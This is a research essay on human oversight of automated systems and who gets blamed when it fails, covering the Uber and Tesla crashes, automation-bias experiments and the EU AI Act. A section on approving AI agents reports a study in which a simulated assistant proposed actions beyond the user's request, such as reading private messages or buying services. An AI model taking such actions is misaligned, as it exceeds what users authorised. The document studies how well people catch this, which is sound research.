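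Investigators found several faults in the car. According to Bus & Motorcoach News, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its classification, so it could not predict her path, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported. By then it was too late, because Uber had not designed the braking system to avoid an imminent collision, which WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) lists as one of the main findings. Uber's software also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever the software was driving.

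Uber's managers had weakened the human safeguard too. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, the managers had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, and that the unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

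In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) nevertheless gave the probable cause as the failure of the driver, Vasquez, to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency, along with Arizona's loose oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.

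Only one of these people and organisations faced criminal charges. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages while a television show played on another phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury decided how much of the fault was the company's.

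The prosecutor cleared Uber more than a year before anyone charged Vasquez, the driver, which complicates the claim that she shielded the company. A more likely explanation is that prosecutors find it easier to prove that a person looked at a phone than that a company's safety culture amounted to a crime. The imbalance is still unfair, but not charging Vasquez would not have led to charges against Uber.

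### The Benavides verdict

A crash in Florida the following year ended differently for the company involved. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot could steer and adjust the speed but relied on the driver to watch the road. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was doing 62 miles an hour when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

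They were bystanders, like Herzberg, but their case went to a civil jury, which in August 2025 put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. CBT News gives the total award as $329 million, with $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla owes the punitive damages plus 33 per cent of the compensation, about $42.6 million, for a total of roughly $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

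McGee accepted his part in the crash. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking, and later agreed that watching for stop signs was his job and not the car's. Tesla argued that this made him the sole cause. Judge Beth Bloom disagreed before the trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). An injury can have several legal causes, she held, and a driver's admission that he failed in his duty does not show that he alone was responsible. The evidence about Tesla included the following:

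- The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alert and did not brake.
- The manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on anywhere, including on this road. The plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac already blocked its own system on unsuitable roads.
- In the three months that McGee owned the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for inattention. He could restart it by pulling over, shifting into park and driving off again. Tesla recorded all this but gave him no extra training and did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

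I think the 23 lockouts are the strongest part of the case, because a company that continues to rely on an overseer it knows keeps failing should expect him to fail again.

Tesla (2025) replied in a motion after the trial that no car could have prevented the 2019 crash, since McGee was pressing the accelerator. It added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so punishing manufacturers will discourage such features. This argument has some merit, because a manufacturer can't make a car that nobody can misuse, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. But if a driver's fault were always a complete defence, manufacturers would have little reason to pay for a lockout that works.

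Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla's appeal was before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit that July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is close to the objection's third premise, since the driver's share of the fault would protect the company from punishment. The argument is weak because punitive damages are for the company's own conduct, which may be reckless even if someone else's was worse. Tesla has a better argument about the amount, which is that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant owes. That would cut the $200 million to about $128 million.

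Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that blaming the driver may no longer work with juries, but one verdict under appeal is weak evidence for that. The contrast with Tempe is probably due as much to the kind of proceeding as to any change in juries' attitudes. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court can only convict or acquit each defendant before it.

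### How a promise of oversight legitimises a flawed tool

In all of these cases, the overseer becomes useful to someone after an accident. Ben Green argues that overseers are also useful beforehand, because a promise of oversight makes a bad tool easier to adopt. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and finds that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them. It also finds that, as a result, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm.

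Suppose a county wants to buy software that predicts which parents will neglect their children. Critics say the software mistakes poverty for neglect. The county answers that a caseworker will review every score, and it buys the software unchanged. The caseworker may have no better way of telling neglect from poverty in the ten minutes available. But the county can now answer its critics, and it can blame the caseworker when a decision is wrong.

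Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This standard is demanding, and whether it is warranted depends largely on how often overseers miss errors, which is a question for experiments. Still, the demand for evidence seems reasonable even to someone more optimistic than Green about overseers, because an agency that expects its caseworkers to catch mistakes can test whether they do.

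Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make a similar complaint about AI companies. They argue that many safety measures, such as monitoring after release, leave operators and users to control risk, "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers or customers. Their title alludes to Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car makers, who had blamed crashes on reckless drivers. Kroll and colleagues draw on decades of research into disasters, which suggests that people in the organisation usually knew of the danger beforehand and did not act on it. Their examples of known dangers include the clogged pipe at Three Mile Island and the sensors on Air France 447.

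### Nine reasons to put a human in the loop

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price think that many of these problems begin with a failure to say what the human is for. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), these three law professors distinguish nine roles. Applied to the drone overseer, they might be:

- *corrective*: she catches the software's errors;
- *resilience*: she takes over or shuts the system down in an emergency;
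- *justificatory*: she gives reasons for decisions, which makes them more legitimate;
- *dignitary*: she spares people the indignity of being handled only by a machine;
- *accountability*: she is someone to hold liable or to censure;
- *stand-in*: her presence shows that the company has done something, or represents human values;
- *friction*: she slows the process down;
- *warm body*: her post preserves a human job;
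- *interface*: she helps customers deal with the system.

Rahwan named only two of these roles, correction and accountability. The longer list helps because the roles require different amounts of control. The overseer needs real control over the drones to correct errors. She can slow deliveries down just by taking her time, and she needs no control at all to serve as a stand-in or a warm body.

A moral crumple zone can form when a company hires someone for one role and people later judge them by another. Suppose the drone company appoints an overseer because the city insists on a human in the control room, and gives her only a chair and a green light. She may be an adequate stand-in. But when drone 14 injures a man, the newspapers will ask why she didn't stop it, as if she were there to correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to state which role the overseer is meant to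 fill and to give her what it requires. That would make such a switch much easier to notice, though it would not settle who is to blame.

### Workers who answer for software

Fatal accidents are rare, and most people who answer for a machine work in offices. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed sixteen American workers about the AI systems they used, asking who made the decisions and who had to answer for them. The researchers sorted the systems into three roles.

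The AI assisted the six doctors by flagging a possible bleed or suggesting a diagnosis, and the doctors made the decisions. They had both the authority and the accountability, so blame had not shifted onto them from anyone else.

For the five bank workers, the AI was an *arbiter*. It approved or refused loans, and the worker passed on the decision. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," said one banker. Another described two friends with very similar finances, only one of whom got a loan. He could only tell the other that he didn't know why. Some workers knew of customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical costs or a natural disaster, and thought the software had overlooked what mattered, but it gave them few ways to add this information or change the result. Lee and colleagues call these workers "explainers-of-record".

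For the remaining five, who included restaurant staff and a recruiting director, the AI was a *manager*. Workers could depart from its instructions or recommendations but had to explain why. The recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Sterz and colleagues warned that this burden can lead an overseer to let doubtful outputs stand.

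Lee and colleagues call the mismatch *accountability-authority asymmetry*. They cite others' research that found something similar among front-line supervisors, who answered for the results of management software they could neither fully understand nor challenge. Their own evidence is limited. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common the asymmetry is, and most of the software scored loans, scheduled shifts or offered recommendations, which is very different from an AI agent that plans its own work. The bankers also describe having to explain decisions more than being punished for them. Having to explain them is still a real burden, though it never appears in an accident report. The customer leaves annoyed with the banker, and the people who chose the software never hear about it.

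### Three replies to the objection

Defenders of oversight can reply that some operators are at fault, and that it would be patronising to treat every overseer as a victim of the system. Vasquez had a phone in use while she was in charge of a two-tonne test vehicle, and McGee reached for his at 62 miles an hour. This reply is right, but it is compatible with the objection, which is only that overseers often lack control. Still, calling someone a moral crumple zone does not by itself excuse them, because we also have to look at what they could have done.

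A second reply, made by Rahwan, is that a named person has a reason to take care. This is plausible for deliberate choices, such as whether to bring a second phone to work, but much less so for attention. McGee already risked death by not watching the road, and 23 lockouts did not change his habits, so the threat of blame after an accident would have given him little extra reason to watch it.

The third reply, that *courts can reach companies*, is the most important because it contradicts the claim that overseers shield anyone. The Benavides verdict shows that a driver's admission of fault does not always protect the manufacturer. But the verdict took more than six years, and it was the first from a federal jury about a fatal crash involving Autopilot. The plaintiffs needed expert witnesses and data from the car. Few people would pursue a case like that over a refused loan or an unfair shift.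 Lawmakers can also limit companies' liability, as a Florida bill described by Electrek would have done for makers of advanced driving systems. The bill died in committee in March 2026 but can be reintroduced in a later session.

The objection shows that people should keep asking who else is responsible after they learn that a system had an overseer, or even that she was guilty. It does not show that oversight always shifts blame or that an overseer is never really at fault.

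### Telling deserved blame from displaced blame

Blame is *displaced* when it falls on someone who does not deserve it, or when it falls on one person and others who deserve it escape. Three questions help to separate this from deserved blame:

1. Could the overseer have prevented the harm with the controls, information and time she had?
2. Would most competent people have done so in her place, with the same training, workload and hours?
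3. Who else could have prevented it, perhaps earlier or more easily, and have they had to answer for it?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, she probably does not deserve blame for the harm, unless she created the problem herself. Porter and colleagues give the example of expecting someone to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly, where the answer to the first question is clearly no. The answer to the third question does not reduce her blame, but it shows whether other people have escaped theirs.

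| Who took the blame | Could they have prevented it? | Would most competent people have? | Who else could have, and did they answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Yes, by leaving the pumps on | Doubtful, given what the instruments showed | Managers and designers, in the official inquiry more than in the press |
| Air France 447 pilots | Yes, by lowering the nose | Uncertain, because the remedy was basic but the warnings were confusing | Airbus and the airline, in the official report but hardly in the headlines |
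| Vasquez | Yes, by watching the road | Many would have lost concentration, but fewer would have used a phone | Uber, which settled with the family and faced no charge |
| McGee | Yes, by watching the road | Yes | Tesla, to which a jury gave a third of the fault |
| The bank workers | No | No | The banks that chose the software, whose managers the customers never met |

The middle column requires the most judgement, and hindsight can distort that judgement. For example, everyone who reads about Flight 447 already knows that the aircraft was stalling. One remedy is to put other trained people in a simulation of the same situation, without telling them what is coming, and count how many do better.

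Vasquez's case is the most instructive because she deserved blame but also took blame that belonged to Uber. She failed to do something she could have done, while Uber, which had removed the second driver and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, faced no criminal penalty. Her supporters and her critics can therefore both be right. The overseer with the two-second alert could not have done what was asked of her, and her employer could have known that before the first drone took off.

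## Experiments on overseers: whether they catch errors, and who is blamed

Researchers can test whether most competent people would have caught an error by having many volunteers or professionals oversee a machine that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often each person notices its errors. They can study blame by changing one detail of the situation at a time and asking overseers how responsible they feel, or asking onlookers whom they blame.

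### Two ways to miss an error

An overseer can miss an error because her attention has drifted, or because she looks carefully and believes the machine anyway.

The decline of attention over time is called *vigilance decrement*. People tend to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, so improving a system can make people worse at overseeing it. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, warns that if AI models rarely make errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. If the drone software misreads one garden in a thousand, its overseer may work for days without seeing a mistake.

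*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Even an alert overseer can have this bias. She may see a shape under a blanket on the camera image, notice the green light beside it, and decide the shape must be a pile of leaves.

Shorter shifts might keep an overseer's attention from drifting, but they won't help an overseer who is alert and trusts the wrong source. Both problems lead to the same wrong answer, so researchers often can't tell from an experiment which one caused it.

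### Forty clinicians and two hundred knees

One experiment on automation bias is unusually informative because it recorded what each person would have decided without the machine. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in MRI scans of 200 knees. The experiment used a crossover design, in which each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without. The researchers chose at random who started with the AI.

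With the AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these mistakes (45.5 per cent), the clinician had diagnosed the knee correctly without the AI and got it wrong after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these mistakes to automation bias.

It would be easy to conclude that clinicians accept nearly half of an AI's errors, but 45.5 per cent is a share of the clinicians' remaining mistakes. The full results look rather different:

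| The clinician's diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI and with it | 79.9% | 5.3% |
| Wrong without it, right with it | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Right without it, wrong with it | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Wrong both times | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| All readings | 90.9% | 9.1% |

When the AI was wrong, the clinicians still reached the right answer about two-thirds of the time. When they had been right on their own, a wrong AI diagnosis misled them in about a quarter of cases. They almost never abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, so carelessness on one of the readings can't explain many of the 132 mistakes. Without the AI, the clinicians made about 1,020 mistakes. The AI eliminated most of these, which is partly why automation bias accounts for a large share of the mistakes they made with it.

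The clinicians and the AI together were also more accurate than either was alone. This makes the experiment one of the better examples of oversight working, although people could easily cite it as proof that oversight fails.

Expertise gave some protection. The AI misled each specialist 1.6 times on average, and each clinician from outside the specialty 4.5 times. But it also helped the non-specialists correct far more mistakes, 36 each compared with four for each specialist. The researchers had shown everyone examples of the AI's errors, displayed its confidence beside each diagnosis, and told the clinicians not to rely on it when confidence was low. Yet the AI misled them most often in a range where its displayed confidence was only 25 per cent, and in interviews afterwards they denied that it had misled them. Companies should therefore not expect to reduce automation bias much by telling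 their overseers about it.

The researchers suggest hiding the AI's diagnosis where it is likely to do more harm than good. They estimate that doing this for 16 of the 200 scans would have reduced the misleading cases from 132 to 77, but would also have lost 27 of the 833 corrections. They calculated this from existing answers, without rerunning the experiment. The clinicians also had no patients in front of them and looked for the same injury 200 times in a row, so the numbers could be quite different in a hospital.

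### Whether a person improves on the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

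For an overseer, the comparison with the AI alone matters more. It suggests that adding a person to a good system often makes its average performance worse. The drone company may still be right to keep her if she prevents the worst accidents, even if she lowers the average a little. Also, in most of these experiments people did a task with an AI's help rather than watching a system do it. Vaccaro and colleagues add that the results varied widely, and that AI agents selected and read the papers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

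The same three researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, it fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. The knee experiment is an exception, since the AI was slightly more accurate than the average clinician and the combination still beat both. One likely reason is that the clinicians could also read the patient's medical history, while the AI had only the scan. An overseer who sees only the AI's output lacks this advantage.

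People can also trust a machine too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Douer and Meyer's students made the same mistake when they trusted their own eyes over a much more accurate light. Telling either group to be more sceptical of the machine would have made their performance worse.

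Researchers disagree about whether explanations from an AI help the people using it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave explanations. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 experiment, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which systematically biased AI models lowered clinicians' accuracy by over eleven percentage points, or by about nine when the models gave explanations. Standard models with explanations raised accuracy by over four points. These results are compatible because the AI is usually right in most experiments, so anything that persuades people to follow it will raise the average. Jabbour's team tested whether explanations help people notice that the AI is wrong, as an overseer needs to, and found that they helped very little.

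### Oversight of hiring and lending

Governments often offer human oversight as a protection against discrimination, but in the largest experiment on this, people were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave hiring or lending decisions to 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from the AI designed to be fair, and others from a generic AI that discriminated. According to a conference summary, both groups took the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases.

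These professionals rejected almost half of the recommendations, but their rejections did not correspond to the AI's bias, and the discrimination persisted. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove every kind of bias.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports a better result for human oversight in recruiting. It scores the gender fairness of the candidates that recruiters considered (higher is fairer). The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters chose among them, the score rose to 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched by hand without the recommendations. The results were fairest when recruiters looked through the recommendations first and then did their own search.

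Oversight may have helped in one case and not the other partly because the studies measured different things. The recruiters could also look for other candidates, whereas someone who can only accept or reject a recommendation has less opportunity to correct a bias. I suspect the kind of error matters too. A torn ligament is visible on one scan, but discrimination is usually a pattern across many decisions, and each refused loan may look reasonable by itself. The agent's refusals to meet students in the research group example had the same problem. If I'm right, a bank that wants to catch discrimination should have someone study a month of decisions together, since asking staff to examine each application more carefully is unlikely to work.

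### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent that writes software may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, for instance to run a command or delete a file. The person who answers is a human-in-the-loop in the strictest sense. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

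To find out how many dangerous requests people would stop, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Vigilance decrement would explain this decline, but so would testers having learned to expect harmless requests.

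Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The people stopped only six commands that auto mode would have let through. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent, so human approval would have added about half a percentage point.

Anthropic makes the product and published these results to explain why it was replacing human approval with the automated check. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many harmless ones auto mode would block. I would not rely on the exact figures, but 13.6 per cent would need a very large correction to look like effective oversight.

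People without a technical background did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of those seven. That figure includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and few would mind. Excluding the call, they approved about a third.

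So one group blocked about 60 per cent of the actions it was supposed to block, and another blocked 13.6 per cent. The designs differ in several ways that could explain this:

- In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions went too far. In Anthropic's, one request in a whole session did.
- Yan described each action in plain language, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous computer command.
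- Yan's participants had nothing to do except supervise, and finished in about eleven minutes. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task.

On all three points, Anthropic's experiment seems closer to an overseer's ordinary working day.

Yan also tested two alternatives to having people review every action. In one group, an AI model let eight of the actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to people. They approved 46.1 per cent of the excessive actions, even though they had fewer harmless requests to distract them.

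The other group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This resembles the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues recommend, but the group stopped only about 40 per cent of excessive actions, compared with about 60 per cent for the people who had no rules. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already been careful, though the experiment can't show this. Yan also recruited some members of the group later, so assignment was not fully random, and four one-word rules are much cruder than the agenda Baum and colleagues propose. Still, the result suggests that people may not use the power to set limits even when they have it. Participants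 in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

Professional developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Reviewing the code may not reveal everything the agent did while writing it, because an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished code.

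As in the knee experiment, awareness of the dangers did not seem to make people more careful. Seventy per cent of developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice said they often approved actions without close review, against 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each person used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, so it cannot establish why.

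Two findings were more hopeful. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several dangerous kinds of action. And when Anthropic's agent presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for single permissions. This may be because plans need correcting more often than commands do. But a plan also gives the person judging it something to think about, so an overseer might do more good by reviewing the drones' routes each morning than by approving four hundred descents.

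### How responsible overseers feel

A person who feels responsible may take more care. Dr Dratsch, a researcher on automation bias in mammography quoted by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), said that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce that bias. Rahwan's case for a human in the loop depends on a similar idea. It therefore matters whether overseers feel responsible in the right cases.

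Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Don't blame me*, using a task much like the drone overseer's. Their 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. A sound signalled that the drone was handing over control. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, so each participant had six, four, two or one to choose from, and that number stayed the same throughout. In the last round, every action led to a crash. The participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were, on a scale from one to seven.

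Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. There was no significant difference among those with two, four or six actions. Participants did not shift the responsibility to the developer, whom they rated about equally responsible in every group. According to the paper's summary, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change either, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one action and with six.

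Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing an overseer's sense of responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. They warn against pseudo-choices and say that participants felt responsible only when their choice was meaningful. I doubt that the experiment shows this. Nobody could have prevented the crash in the last round, so a person with two available actions would have crashed whichever she chose. Yet people with two actions felt as responsible as those with six. Appearing to have a choice seems to have been enough. If so, a company could make an overseer feel responsible by giving her a second option, even a useless one.

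The single-action group also made the best decisions in the first nine rounds, because the AI always left the correct action available. The other three groups did not differ in accuracy, so restricting people's choices improved safety only when it left them a single action. A real system would sometimes remove the correct action, and a person left with one option could then object only by rejecting it. Participants rejected all their options in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. They were not trained overseers, and nobody could get hurt, so people who supervise real drones may feel differently.

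Douer and Meyer had earlier compared the share of responsibility that their entropy formula assigns to an ideally rational person with the share people took on in practice and the share they felt they had. They used the factory task with the rectangles and the coloured light. In the first experiment, 60 students each tried both an accurate light and a less accurate one, half of them on an easy version of the task and half on a hard one. Another 30 took part in the second, which used only the hard task and two accurate lights. The calculated and measured shares are scored from 0 to 1, and the felt share from 1 to 7.

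| Task and light | Calculated | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, less accurate light | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Easy task, accurate light | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| Hard task, less accurate light | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Hard task, accurate light | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Second experiment: hard task, accurate light | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: hard task, accurate light with many false alarms | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

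The students' sense of their own influence closely matched the measured scores, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six rows. Both the students' sense of influence and the measured scores differed most from the formula when the light was far better than the student. The students' sense of influence seems to have come mainly from how good they thought the light was, and less from how much they had actually contributed. Their judgments of another person's responsibility followed much the same pattern as their judgments of their own.

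The sense of responsibility changed gradually among the students in Douer and Meyer's experiment, while among Faas and colleagues' participants it stayed level until they had no choice left. But Douer and Meyer asked how far people had relied on the light, which is about influence, while Faas and colleagues asked about moral responsibility after a crash. A person can believe both that the machine had more influence than they did and that they are still morally responsible for the crash. The experiments also changed different things. Douer and Meyer varied how good the machine was, and Faas and colleagues varied how many options it left. Neither experiment shows that people who feel responsible make better overseers.

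### Whom observers blame

Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues published the best-known experiment on how people blame overseers in 2020. They asked people to divide the blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, one driving and the other able to step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. But when a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

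This is close to what Elish's moral crumple zone would predict. In crashes like the one in Tempe, both the human and the software make mistakes, and the experiment suggests that the public will then blame the software too little, and so perhaps also the company that wrote it. But people did not blame a human who had done nothing wrong just for being there, which limits Elish's claim.

Mock jurors showed a different kind of unfairness in an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in 2025. They read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient toward the radiologist if they were told how often the AI raised false alarms. The radiologist had missed the same thing in each version, although overlooking something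 after a warning is arguably a worse mistake.

A radiologist who expects jurors to punish disagreement with the AI has a reason to go along with it, even when their own reading is better. The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed faced the same pressure. Blame of this kind would encourage automation bias, whereas Dratsch hopes accountability will reduce it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people are judged on how carefully they decided or only on whether they disagreed with the machine.

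In a third set of experiments, people blamed machines as readily as humans. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) drew on 100 real cases from Florida, where courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In two studies with 200 people each, participants read about decisions to grant or deny bail. One study compared AI and human advisers, and the other compared AI and human decision-makers. Participants rated the AI and the humans on eight kinds of responsibility, including blame, liability and the task of protecting the defendant's rights.

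People assigned similar amounts of blame, liability and causal responsibility to the AI and to the human doing the same job. They gave humans more responsibility for present and future duties, such as having the task or the authority to prevent further offences by the defendant. They expected both to justify their decisions.

This seems to contradict Awad and colleagues, who found that people blamed the machine less than the human. But Lima and colleagues compared an AI with a human in the same role, while Awad and colleagues had a human and a machine share control of one car. When both make mistakes in the same crash, people may focus on the human and overlook the machine. A bail decision also allows more time for deliberation than a crash, which takes seconds. Lima and colleagues did not test whether a judge who approves an AI's bad advice would be blamed more than the AI.

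In all three sets of experiments, people read short accounts that told them who had done what. After a real accident such as the one in Tempe, the public may see a video of the driver well before it learns what the company did. People who can divide blame sensibly when given a written account may therefore decide who is at fault long before they know enough to judge.

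## What the law requires of overseers, and who is liable

A court usually knows far more about an accident than the public did in the first week, and it has to apply rules that existed beforehand. For autonomous systems, those rules cover who must provide oversight and who pays when it fails. EU law sets detailed requirements for oversight, although most of them do not apply yet. The rules on liability have more gaps, and they offer much more help to someone who breaks a leg than to someone who is refused a loan.

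### What providers must build

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the administration of justice. Annex I covers AI in products that must already meet EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 is mainly about the provider. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build the means of oversight into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to

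- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all; and
- bring the system to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button.

This list covers most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. It has little on self-control and nothing on intentions, so a bonus for completed deliveries would not obviously breach it. The item on automation bias is probably the weakest, because it requires a provider to help people stay aware of the bias, and awareness did little to protect the clinicians who read the knee scans.

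Article 14 specifies a number of overseers for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that identifies faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one false match in a hundred. But they look at the same blurred picture and know that the software has already matched it, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could be much closer to one in ten.

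The rule also has a large exception, since lawmakers can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A small border post may have only one officer on duty at night, but these are the uses in which a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

### What deployers must staff

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

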